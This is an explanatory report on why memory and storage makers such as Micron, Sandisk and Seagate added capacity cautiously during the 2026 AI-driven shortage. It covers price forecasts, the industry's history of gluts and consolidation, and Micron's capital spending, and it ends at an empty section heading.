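# Why memory and storage makers declined to rush capacity during the 2026 AI shortage

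## What ran short, and what did the January 2026 reporting say?

From late 2025, companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) ordered computer memory and data storage faster than manufacturers could supply them. Within a year, memory prices had risen to several times their former level, and PC and smartphone makers had trouble getting enough parts. High prices usually lead producers to build more capacity, but in January 2026 journalists expected the main US producers, Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate, to add it slowly, and argued that the companies had good reasons to do so.

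### Four products and their makers

DRAM is the fast working memory in servers, PCs and phones. It holds whatever a processor is using at the moment and loses it when the power goes off. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate the market together with Micron. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of worldwide DRAM revenue, SK Hynix had 28.7% and Micron had 20.6%, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), which uses figures from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices. A Chinese maker, CXMT, had about 9%, according to figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026).

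High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and mount the stack beside an AI processor so that a lot of data can move between the two at once. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also make HBM.

NAND flash, the storage inside phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), keeps its data without power. Samsung had 28% of NAND revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix had 19%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). The other large makers outside China are Micron, Kioxia of Japan, and Sandisk, which Western Digital spun off in 2025.

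Nearline hard drives store data magnetically on spinning disks. They are slower than flash but hold a lot of data for their price, and data centers buy them for bulk storage. Only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba make them.

An AI data center needs HBM, DRAM, flash and hard drives because each does a job that the others do badly or expensively. The processor reads a model's parameters from HBM. The rest of the server uses ordinary DRAM, and demand for it has grown with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling other software. 凤凰网 reported Counterpoint's finding that cloud operators now install two AI processors for every general-purpose one, down from four. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM. Flash holds data that doesn't fit in memory. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does*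 (2026) describes a Kioxia demonstration in which SSDs attached to an Nvidia rack held a large collection of records and the processors fetched the ones they needed. Hard drives store the large volume of data that isn't needed quickly.

The hard drive shortage also increased demand for flash, which was already scarce. In early January, the Wall Street Journal columnist Dan Gallagher (2026), in *Memory Stocks Surge as Shortage Expected to Worsen*, cited Morgan Stanley analysts who saw cloud companies turning to SSDs because they could not get enough hard drives. The analysts thought SSDs were a poor choice on total cost. Soon afterwards, Western Digital, Sandisk and Seagate all indicated that customers had reserved their capacity for the calendar year, according to Constellation Research's *Storage becomes more strategic amid AI buildout*.

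PC and phone makers got less memory because memory companies could serve data centers quickest by redirecting existing production. TrendForce noted in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) that DRAM makers were moving their most advanced processes and new capacity toward servers as the year began. US cloud companies locked in supply, and other buyers had to accept higher prices for what remained, according to StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that phone makers' DRAM allotments were still tight in the autumn even though they were building fewer phones, and that the supply for PCs might shrink in 2027. TrendForce expected smartphone production to fall 15% to 20% in 2026, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease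 in Second Half of 2027*.

### Gallagher's column of January 11

In a Wall Street Journal column on January 11, 2026, Gallagher expected memory and storage makers to be cautious about increasing production, even though high prices normally encourage it. These companies had been through violent swings in their markets, including heavy losses in 2023.

In the column, Gallagher cited forecasts that Sandisk would raise its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on buildings and equipment, by 18% while its revenue rose 44%. Sandisk's capital intensity, meaning capex divided by revenue, would therefore fall by about 18%, for example from $10 to $8.20 per $100 of sales. Seagate's capex would rise only enough to stay near 4% of revenue.

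The column gave a forecast that storage shipments would still grow by 19% a year, compared with 14% over the past decade. At 19% a year, shipments double in four years instead of a little over five.

Investors did not seem to mind the restraint. Share prices at three of the firms more than doubled in 2025, and Gallagher reported that Sandisk's shares rose 25% on January 6. Bloomberg's *‘This Time Is Different’* (2026) described a very different mood from Gallagher's column, with many investors now thinking that AI was changing the industry's cyclical nature and that comparisons with past share prices no longer meant much. If they were right, the makers would lose sales by being cautious. Gallagher's argument required only that managers who remembered the last slump would be slower than shareholders to believe the industry had changed, whether or not it had.

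### How prices moved

Memory makers sell much of their output to large buyers at contract prices, typically renegotiated every quarter. TrendForce forecasts how much these prices will change each quarter, and it repeatedly raised its forecasts in the first months of the shortage. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast fourth-quarter increase for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) from 8–13% to 18–23%. SemiMedia (2025) reported that the forecast had reached 45–50% by late November. DRAMeXchange's *NAND Flash Wafer Supply Tightens Further* (2025) reported that some contract prices for NAND flash wafers, the silicon discs on which the chips are made, rose by more than 60% in November alone.

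The first quarter of 2026 repeated the pattern. In January, Evertiq reported that TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 55–60%. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised that forecast to 90–95% and projected that PC DRAM prices would at least double in three months. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* gave a forecast nearly as steep for the second quarter.

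The forecasts did not come down until July. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) attributed the change to PC and phone makers reaching the limit of what they could afford. Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reported that suppliers were still signalling increases of around 30%, at least as an opening bid. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) projected that the slower pace would continue into the fourth quarter, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) extended it into 2027.

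| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, change on previous quarter | NAND flash, change on previous quarter | Forecast reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | no overall figure | SemiMedia |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% | TrendForce |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | EMSNow |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | DRAMeXchange |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% | Evertiq |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 0 to −5% | EconoTimes (DRAM), GeekRadar (NAND) |

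These figures are forecasts. Multiplied together, they put the contract price of conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 at 5.4 to 6.5 times its level in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue gives a rough check. DRAM revenue rose by 29.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), well short of the forecast 45–50% rise in prices. Unless shipments fell sharply, the makers did not collect increases of that size on everything they sold. In the third quarter of 2026 the forecast seems to have been too low, since revenue rose by 24.5% against a predicted price rise of 13–18%.

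DRAM revenue grew about 4.6-fold in a year. It was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in SemiMedia, and more than $192 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint found a similar increase, and TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that shipments had grown by only about 4%. Even if shipments had grown by a fifth, average prices would have had to nearly quadruple to account for that revenue.

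In July TrendForce estimated a surprisingly small shortfall, with DRAM supply in 2026 only 1% to 2% below demand, according to DRAMeXchange. A gap that size can raise prices sharply when buyers have no substitute. A cloud company that has already paid for processors and a building will pay a great deal for the memory it needs to use them. In August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capex for the year. The shortfall estimate probably also leaves out a good deal of demand that high prices had already eliminated, such as demand for memory in phones that were never built.

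The newest figures show DRAM prices still rising, but more slowly. On December 1, 박 reported, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and by 15–20% with HBM included. Part of the slowdown comes from long-term agreements, multi-year supply contracts that cap the price and now cover about half of all purchases. TrendForce expects NAND prices to start falling in early 2027. Its central forecast for conventional DRAM has the first broad decline a year later, in the first quarter of 2028, as GeekRadar reported. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds memory modules from other firms' chips, was more pessimistic, telling Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, that supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028.

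### Three claims about the makers

Saying that the makers "held back" could mean that they did not expand at all, that they expanded more slowly than demand grew, or that they deliberately kept supply short to keep prices high. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about data storage on a personal site, attributes the DRAM shortage partly to manufacturers "declining to build new fab capacity" after the COVID-era glut, a phrase that could mean any of the three.

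Gallagher's column contradicts the claim that there was no expansion. Sandisk and Seagate were both going to spend more, and shipments were going to grow faster than they had for a decade. The narrower claim that companies built few new flash factories may be close to the truth. In I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*, TrendForce expected more of the year's NAND investment to go into upgrading processes than into adding capacity. Such upgrades get more storage out of each wafer, so a company can raise its output without putting up a building.

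The column supports the claim that expansion was slower than demand, but its spending figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because revenue rises with prices. If a company sells the same amount of flash as last year at prices 44% higher, its revenue rises 44%, and an 18% increase in capex looks rather generous given that its sales volume is flat. Comparing capex with revenue therefore shows how much of its windfall a company reinvested, but doesn't show much about whether its factories were keeping up with orders. Price changes are better evidence, because prices multiplied even as shipments grew, which could hardly have happened unless buyers wanted much more than the makers were producing.

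The column's numbers can't show whether the makers kept supply short on purpose, because a company that fears another glut and a company that wants to protect its margins will both keep capex low. Gallagher's explanation was fear of another glut. Some of the trade reporting suggests a more deliberate choice. Evertiq's January article described suppliers as maintaining "disciplined output strategies", and in October Han (2026) wrote in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that manufacturers were continuing to restrict shipments. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters.

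If that describes the whole market, it is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast, which 박 reported five weeks later, that total DRAM shipments would rise in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity and moved to newer processes. Both could be true if Han's sources were speaking for buyers outside the data-center trade, whose allotments 蘇 also described as tight or likely to shrink. A phone maker whose memory has gone to a server company gets less, and may well call that a restriction, even when total shipments are rising.

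## Why have memory shortages so often ended in gluts?

In January 2026, managers who feared another glut could point to the industry's financial record. Bauer, Burghardt and colleagues (2016), in *Memory*, a study for the consulting firm McKinsey, found that memory makers created no economic value between 1996 and 2012, meaning that they earned no more than investors could have made by putting the money elsewhere. From 2001 to 2012 alone, they sold about $300 billion of DRAM. Shortages brought some very profitable years in that period, but the gluts that followed wiped out the profits.

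### How high prices lead to overbuilding

DRAM chips that follow the same standard are close to interchangeable, so makers compete mostly on the price of a gigabyte, and a maker with higher costs than its rivals can't charge more to cover them. Costs also fall quickly. Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, gives the example of a 4-megabit chip that cost around $40 when makers first produced it in volume and about $2 within four years. To keep up, a maker has to build larger factories or move to a newer process that gets more bits out of each wafer. Either way, it has more memory to sell, even if demand hasn't grown.

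Chip factories are expensive and slow to build. Lee puts the cost of the smallest efficient one at $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004, and Bauer and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge one at up to $10 billion by 2014. A new factory takes years to reach full output, but demand can jump within months, as it did in late 2025. Until then, makers can get only a little more out of their existing factories, so the price rises until enough buyers give up.

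The price has to rise a long way, because memory buyers don't cut back much in the short run. A company that has designed a laptop around 16 gigabytes of DRAM needs that much for each one it sells, and will usually pay more rather than stop production. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes memory demand as elastic, meaning that buyers respond strongly to price. That is plausible over several years, since cheap memory encourages designers to put more of it into the next phone or server, but revenue figures suggest that buyers respond less within a single year. Makers produced a lot more DRAM in 2007 than in 2006, but according to Bauer and colleagues their combined revenue fell from $34.0 billion to $31.6 billion. If buyers had responded strongly to the lower prices, revenue should have risen.

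High prices then encourage every maker to build at the same time. Each has record profits to spend and lenders eager to provide more. None of them knows exactly what the others are planning, and they can't legally agree to build less (several DRAM makers pleaded guilty to price-fixing in the 2000s). They may also overestimate demand from their order books. Patel and colleagues describe how buyers who feared running out during the pandemic ordered two or three times what they needed, so makers struggled to tell real demand from panic. The new factories open at about the same time, often after the excess orders have disappeared, and prices collapse.

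Economists describe this kind of market with the cobweb model. Farming is the usual example. When pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs, all the pigs reach market together, the price drops, and farmers then breed too few. Kerekes (2016), in *a simple guide to semiconductor memory boom-bust cycles*, calls this "hog cycle" the best analogy for the memory business of the 1980s. The model assumes that producers expect today's price to last, that their output arrives after a fixed delay, and that the price then adjusts until buyers take all of it.

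Whether the swings grow or die away depends on how strongly each side responds to price. Suppose a 1% higher price cuts purchases by e% and raises the next round of output by s%. If P is the price as a multiple of its balanced level, then

P(next) = P(now)^(−s/e)

When supply responds to price more strongly than demand does (s is larger than e), each price swing is bigger than the one before. For illustration, if e is 0.25, s is 0.5 and the price starts 20% too high, makers add about 10% to output and the next price is 31% too low. So a market whose buyers respond weakly to price can be unstable even if its producers expand fairly cautiously.

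The model fits memory only roughly. A pig goes to market once, but a chip factory adds to supply every month for years, so a memory glut can last until demand catches up. Memory makers also know that high prices don't last, which the farmers in the model never learn. Gluts happen anyway because a maker that sees one coming can still expect to lose more by stopping than by carrying on.

### Why factories keep running at a loss

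Closing a few factories would end a glut quickly, but makers are slow to do it because most of the cost of a memory chip is money they have already spent. Suppose a gigabyte costs $3 to produce, of which $2 is its share of the building and machines and $1 pays for materials, power and staff. If the price falls to $1.50, the maker loses $1.50 on every gigabyte it sells, but it would lose $2 on every gigabyte it stopped making. It therefore does better to keep the factory running until the price drops below $1.

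Micron's 2023 accounts look much like this. Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) reports a net loss of $5.83 billion for the year to August, yet its operations brought in $1.56 billion of cash. The largest item separating the two figures is $7.76 billion of depreciation and amortization, the yearly accounting charge for equipment and other assets it had already bought.

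Choices that make sense for each maker keep the whole market oversupplied. Bauer and colleagues found that memory companies tended to run their factories at full capacity even when demand dropped. Makers also continue node transitions, the moves to newer manufacturing processes, during a slump. Samsung's newest DRAM process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than an older one, according to Patel and colleagues, so a company that switches can start fewer wafers and still ship more memory.

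Makers do stop producing when the price no longer covers their running costs and they run out of cash. In late 2008 one common DRAM chip sold for less than its materials cost. Lee reports that by March 2009 the Taiwanese makers Powerchip and Promos were using only 23% and 15% of their capacity. Samsung was still at 89%, and Micron, which was also losing money, was at 100%.

### What a small mistake in supply costs

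Some invented numbers show how lopsided the stakes are. Suppose that demand has a constant elasticity of −0.25, so that a 1% higher price reduces purchases by about 0.25%. If supply, price and revenue all equal 1 when the market is in balance, then

price = supply^(−4)

revenue = price × supply = supply^(−3)

| Supply compared with balance | Price | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% short | +23% | +17% |
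| 5% over | −18% | −14% |
| 10% over | −32% | −25% |

Profit swings more than revenue because costs hardly change. An industry with $100 billion of revenue and $80 billion of mostly fixed costs makes $20 billion when supply matches demand. If supply is 5% short, it makes about $37 billion, and if supply is 10% over, it loses $5 billion. Makers have to guess demand years ahead and will certainly be off by a few percent, so they do better to guess low.

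Prices rose far more in 2026 than they would have in this example, where the 1% to 2% shortfall that TrendForce estimated would raise the price by only 4% to 8%.

The industry has overbuilt even though guessing low is so profitable, because the table describes all the makers together and a single maker faces different incentives. If there are twenty makers of equal size and one raises its output by 10%, total supply rises by only 0.5%, the price falls by 2%, and that maker's revenue rises by nearly 8%. If all twenty do the same, everyone's revenue falls by 25%. But a maker that held back while the other nineteen expanded would lose about 30%. Leaving aside the cost of the new factory, each maker therefore earns more by expanding than by holding back, whatever the others do.

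### From about twenty DRAM makers to three

In the early 1990s, DRAM had about twenty significant makers, according to Patel and colleagues. Windows PCs needed roughly four times as much memory as the text-based machines they replaced, and in 1993 and 1994 demand exceeded supply even with most factories running at full capacity. Gross margins at the leading suppliers rose well above 50%. Japanese and Korean companies expanded aggressively, and in 1995 and 1996 chipmakers announced plans for about fifty factories. By then the shortage had become a glut, and prices fell by more than 60%.

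Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* dates the first two consecutive years in which DRAM's price per bit fell by at least half to 1997 and 1998. Then the dot-com boom collapsed, and profits across the chip industry went from their highest in 2000 to their lowest in 2001, according to Bauer and colleagues. They list Hitachi, IBM, LG Electronics, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Texas Instruments among the diversified companies that eventually gave up on memory.

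The survivors went through the same sequence again in 2006, according to Lee's history. PC sales stayed strong after Christmas, partly because of demand in China. Samsung had switched some DRAM lines to flash, which left DRAM short. Makers expected Windows Vista to raise demand further, since forecasters thought it would at least double the memory in each PC. Powerchip's operating margin was 43% in the last quarter of 2006, compared with Samsung's 31%. Taiwan's financial sector provided about $25 billion to the island's DRAM makers. Elpida, a Japanese company, announced that it would overtake Samsung after 2010, and it planned four new factories with Powerchip. The industry's combined DRAM and flash capacity rose from about 850,000 wafers a month in 2005 to about 2.1 million in 2008, according to Bauer and colleagues.

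Vista came out in January 2007 and did little for memory sales. By April contract prices were close to running costs, and by the summer most makers other than Samsung were losing money. The industry kept expanding anyway. Samsung's DRAM output in the second quarter was 31% higher than a year earlier, and Qimonda, a German maker, decided to build a new factory in Singapore. The press called it a game of chicken. Lee thinks the makers had reasonably concluded from earlier years that a company that gave up market share would be weaker in every later slump, because the largest producer had the lowest costs and nearly always made a profit. The imaginary maker with nineteen rivals has much the same reason to expand.

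Powerchip, Elpida and Hynix announced production cuts in September 2008, well over a year after the losses began and just before the financial crisis froze demand and credit. The price of one standard chip fell from a high of $2.29 that year to $0.58. World DRAM capacity shrank by nearly 20%, according to TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2009), with the Taiwanese companies cutting the most. Lee puts the industry's losses for the first three quarters of 2008 at $8 billion.

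Governments then slowed the shakeout. IEEE Spectrum reported that in early 2009 Germany and Taiwan organized bailouts, South Korean banks rescued makers there, and analysts worried that the aid would prolong the downturn. Qimonda still filed for insolvency in January 2009. Japan's state development bank put 30 billion yen into Elpida, which kept going for three more years before filing for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, owing $5.6 billion. Micron agreed to buy it that July. Taiwan's government tried to merge the local makers into a single state-backed company, but their owners couldn't agree, and most eventually left the business.

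One analyst had told IEEE Spectrum he never believed DRAM would consolidate to two or three companies. By 2013 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had more than 90% of the market, while the ten largest makers together had about 80% in 1995.

Unlike DRAM, flash never had many manufacturers to consolidate, and most of the deals only changed who owned existing factories. Western Digital agreed to buy SanDisk for $19 billion in 2015, and SK Hynix later bought Intel's flash business. Western Digital and Kioxia, which already manufactured flash together, were discussing a merger in early 2023, according to Fortune (2023), but they remained separate. NAND flash still has more competitors than DRAM, with five large makers outside China.

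With only three large makers, each has less to gain from expanding, because the extra supply lowers the price of its large existing output. In the example, a maker with more than a quarter of the market loses revenue by expanding alone. With the DRAM shares of the third quarter of 2026, a 10% increase in its own output would cut Samsung's revenue by about 5% and SK Hynix's by about 2%. Micron, the smallest of the three, would gain about 1%, which might not cover the cost of the factory. These figures depend heavily on the assumed elasticity, but they show how a few large companies could hold back out of self-interest when twenty small ones could not.

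### Two more gluts with three makers

For a while, consolidation seemed to have ended the cycle of shortage and glut. DRAM prices were stable from 2013, and Lee observed that the three remaining makers were earning large profits while restraining their capacity. He predicted that the cycle would eventually disappear as long as no newcomers could enter and no outside technology displaced DRAM. Bauer and colleagues thought the makers had behaved "more rationally" since 2012, but warned that new Samsung and SK Hynix factories might bring periods of oversupply.

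Cloud companies then began buying servers with much more memory, and prices rose sharply. Makers raised their DRAM capital spending by 81% in 2017, to $16.3 billion, and Design & Reuse's *DRAM Market Braces For Slower Growth* gives a forecast of another 40% increase for 2018. Each new process now added fewer bits per wafer, so this spending increased supply by less than it once would have, but still by enough to cause a glut. In the third quarter of 2018, SK Hynix had an operating margin of 66% on DRAM and Micron 62%, but DRAMeXchange already expected sharply falling prices to end the run of record results. Cloud companies slowed their purchases as the new supply arrived. SK Hynix's operating margin across all its products was 10% for 2019, according to results carried by TechPowerUp.

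The pandemic brought the next boom, as people bought laptops to work at home and data centers expanded to serve them. Patel and colleagues argue that makers, still wary after 2019, spent cautiously and preferred upgrading existing factories to building new ones. Micron's accounts only partly support this, since its capex in fiscal 2022 was $12.0 billion, or 39% of its revenue. Demand fell in 2022 as inflation and rising interest rates discouraged people from buying phones and PCs, and device makers had stockpiles of parts they no longer needed.

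Estimates of the unsold stock vary. In January 2023, Fortune reported that memory inventories had more than tripled to three or four months' supply, while TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* gives 31 weeks, or about seven months, for the first quarter of that year. That April, Lee and Yang (2023) reported for Reuters that chip prices had fallen by about 70% in nine months.

Most makers reacted quickly. Kioxia cut the number of wafers it started by about 30% from October 2022 (*Notice Regarding Adjustment to Flash Memory Production*, 2022). Micron had just announced, in a release carried by TechPowerUp, that it would cut spending on chipmaking equipment by nearly 50%. In late October, SK Hynix (2022) announced that it would more than halve its investment in 2023 and reduce output of its less profitable products. Micron extended its production cuts the next summer (*Further reducing wafer starts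 to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND*, 2023).

Samsung held out against cutting production. It usually kept spending through slumps to emerge with better factories than its rivals. Asia News Network's *Samsung posts worst quarterly earnings in 14 years* recalls that the company had insisted it would not cut production artificially. In April 2023 it gave way and promised a "meaningful" reduction. Neither its officials nor analysts could remember it announcing one before, according to Lee and Yang. Samsung forecast a 96% fall in quarterly profit the same day, but its shares rose 4.5% in early trading, evidently because shareholders cared more about the coming cut in supply than about the lost profit.

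The makers' results show what the slump cost them. SK Hynix (2024) reported its worst figures for the full year, although it had returned to an operating profit by the final quarter. The figure for Samsung's full-year chip loss comes from NECN, and its investment figures come from Samsung (2024) and an earlier company release on TechPowerUp.

| Maker | Loss in 2023 | Production | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
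| Micron (year to August) | $5.7 billion operating, $5.8 billion net | Wafer starts cut by nearly 30% from 2022 peak | $7.0 billion, down from $12.0 billion |
| SK Hynix | 7.73 trillion won operating, 9.14 trillion won net | Gradual cuts, mainly in less profitable products | Planned cut of more than 50% |
| Samsung's chip division | 14.88 trillion won | "Meaningful" cut from April 2023 | 48.4 trillion won, up from 47.9 trillion won |

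The operating losses add up to about $23 billion at early-2024 exchange rates. This total is a little rough because Samsung's division also makes other kinds of chips and Micron's fiscal year ended in August. Still, the combined losses of $5 billion projected in a January 2023 Fortune report, when the slump was already well under way, were too low by a factor of about four.

### Did executives learn from the gluts?

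The caution of 2026 is often explained as a lesson executives learned in 2023, but people had offered this kind of explanation before, which is a reason to doubt it. Gallagher's column comes close to it, and Patel and colleagues write that the pandemic cycle left makers with "a stronger appreciation for disciplined capex".

In 2016 Bauer and colleagues found that memory executives were promising on earnings calls to put profit ahead of market share, and some companies had hired experts from the oil and gas industry, which has similar economics. The following year DRAM makers raised their capital spending by 81%. In September 2018 Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said he expected the industry to be "a lot more stable than it has ever been" (De Maesschalck, 2018, *Is this time different for the DRAM market?*), but prices were falling within weeks. Memory companies again promised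 steadier earnings during the pandemic boom, arguing that management was more disciplined and the chips had new uses. Fortune noted that one of the worst routs in the industry's history began less than a year later.

The three DRAM makers kept these promises in 2013 and 2014, holding back capacity even though they were making good money. They abandoned that restraint in 2017, when profits were much larger. The pandemic glut owed at least as much to a collapse in demand as to overbuilding, so a maker could have kept its promise and still lost billions.

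Anyone who studied older slumps, however, would have concluded that the winners build through the bad years. According to Lee, American makers cut investment in the downturns of the 1970s and lost the lead to Japanese companies that kept building. Samsung overtook the Japanese in a later downturn. Elpida and Qimonda acted on much the same reasoning in 2007.

Makers do seem to cut back sooner in a downturn than they once did. In the 2007 slump they lost money for more than a year before making big production cuts. In 2022 Kioxia, SK Hynix and Micron all cut production or investment within months of the downturn, and even Samsung followed the next spring. None of them went bankrupt. But cutting output promptly after prices fall is easier than turning down an expansion while prices are still rising.

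Low spending after a slump doesn't prove that a company has become more cautious either, because one that has just lost billions may be unable to spend more. Micron's long-term debt nearly doubled in fiscal 2023, to $13.1 billion. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra attributed the industry's limits on capex to poor profitability. He also described a policy of keeping supply tight while maintaining Micron's share of the bits shipped worldwide. A company with that policy has to expand whenever its rivals do, so its restraint depends on theirs. Lee's prediction of a calmer industry also depended on newcomers staying out, but by 2026 CXMT had entered the market and, as a small maker, had much more to gain than to lose by expanding.

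The 2023 cuts left Micron with less capacity whether or not it kept holding back production, because it moved some of its idle machines to its newest processes, which take more steps per wafer. The same equipment could then handle fewer wafers a month. Mehrotra expected wafer starts to stay well below 2022 levels for the foreseeable future, assumed that other makers had lost capacity in the same way, and warned that it would take a long time to add back. The cuts ended the glut but contributed to the next shortage. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* warns that the factories now being built could cause another crash.

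## How far did the makers hold back their spending?

Micron spent $27.4 billion on buildings and equipment in its 2026 fiscal year, about twice as much as the year before. Its revenue grew even faster, so this spending fell from 37% to 20.5% of revenue. Readers could conclude that the company was expanding rapidly or cutting back, depending on which figure they use.

### Micron kept raising its plans

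Micron's capex was about $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on August 28, 2025. *Earnings call transcript* gives its first plan for fiscal 2026 as $18 billion, mostly for DRAM. That plan was ambitious, because Micron's operations had brought in only about $17.5 billion of cash in fiscal 2025 and the company still had more debt than cash and investments.

By the time Gallagher's column appeared in January, Micron had already raised its spending plan to about $20 billion, 45% more than it had spent the year before. Micron announced the increase on December 17 in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), where it also promised to stay "disciplined with our capex plans".

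This is hard to reconcile with a claim in the January reporting that Seagate was the only one of the four US companies planning a substantial increase. The claim is wrong if it refers to dollars but makes some sense if it refers to spending as a share of sales. Micron had just reported quarterly revenue of $13.6 billion and expected $18.7 billion in the next quarter. If quarterly revenue had then stayed at $18.7 billion, the total for the year would have been about $70 billion and the planned capex would have been 29% of it, down from 37%. Gallagher expected Seagate's much lower ratio to stay at about 4%.

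Some analysts also thought Micron was spending too cautiously. Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Micron’s Q4 Earnings Call* reports that in December CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald questioned the company's apparently conservative spending. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, replied that the main limit on supply was cleanroom space, the dust-free area a company needs before it can install chipmaking tools. If he was right, a bigger budget for tools would have added little supply in 2026.

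The plan grew twice more before the year ended.

| Date of announcement | Fiscal 2026 (to September 3, 2026) | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $18 billion | |
| December 2025 | About $20 billion | |
| March 2026 | More than $25 billion | At least $10 billion more than in 2026 |
| June 2026 | About $27 billion | Higher, with construction making up over half of the increase |
| September 2026 | $27.4 billion (actual) | About $25 billion in the first half, more in the second |

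The March figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026), the June figures from Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026), and the plan for fiscal 2027 from 鲍's *美光电话会*. Micron will spend $50 billion in fiscal 2027 even if its spending in the second half only matches the first, more than three and a half times what it spent in 2025. Murphy attributed the increase to long-term customer contracts, which made demand easier to predict, and to how long it takes to build a factory.

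The January description of a cautious company was already doubtful for Micron when it appeared, and it was out of date by March. The December plan understated the year's spending by more than a quarter.

### Why capital intensity fell while spending doubled

As with the January forecasts for Sandisk, a falling ratio can reflect higher prices rather than slower building. Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) reports revenue of $37.4 billion for fiscal 2025. Revenue rose to $133.2 billion in fiscal 2026, mostly because of higher prices. According to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, Micron expected DRAM shipments to grow a little over 20% in calendar 2026 and NAND shipments about 20%.

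If Micron's revenue had risen by 22%, roughly in line with shipments, to about $46 billion, its $27.4 billion of capex would have been 60% of revenue, compared with 37% the year before. That calculation exaggerates Micron's willingness to spend, since at the old prices it would have had neither the money nor much reason to spend so heavily. But it shows that the ratio fell only because prices rose.

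The quarterly figures, which show the timing, come from Micron's December remarks, Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026), Micron (2026) and 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). The capex forecast in the last row comes from 信報's *美股業績丨美光季績勝估計 上調盈利及資本開支預測*. Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capex.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Capex | Capital intensity | Free cash flow |
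|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $13.6 billion | $4.5 billion | 33% | $3.9 billion |
| February 2026 | $23.9 billion | $5.0 billion | 21% | $6.9 billion |
| May 2026 | $41.5 billion | $7.1 billion | 17% | $18.3 billion |
| September 2026 | $54.2 billion | $10.8 billion | 20% | $33.2 billion |
| Forecast for November 2026 | $61.5 billion | $11.5 billion | 19% | Well above $33 billion |

Quarterly capex more than doubled during fiscal 2026, but revenue quadrupled, so capex fell as a share of revenue. Nearly all of that fall had happened by May, and since then spending has roughly kept up with sales.

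Micron reports these capex figures net of government incentives. In the nine months to May 2026, it paid $19.6 billion for property and equipment and received $3.0 billion in incentives, so governments covered about 15% of the cost. The net figures show what Micron itself spent on the expansion, but they understate how much it was building and installing.

Cash flow is a better guide to restraint than revenue because it shows what Micron could have afforded. The company put about 79% of the cash from its operations into capex in fiscal 2025 and 31% in fiscal 2026. Its operations brought in $72 billion more in fiscal 2026 than the year before, while capex rose by less than $14 billion, so about 19 cents of each extra dollar went into buildings and equipment.

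Micron could hardly have spent the rest immediately, since more than three quarters of the year's cash arrived in the last two quarters and a company can't order a cleanroom in June and fill it with machines by September. 财联社 put Micron's cash and investments at $73.5 billion on September 3 and its debt at $5.2 billion. That was enough to repay all the debt and cover two and a half years of capex at the 2026 rate. A lack of money may well have limited Micron's plans in autumn 2025, but it no longer did a year later.

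### Spending at Samsung, SK Hynix and Sandisk

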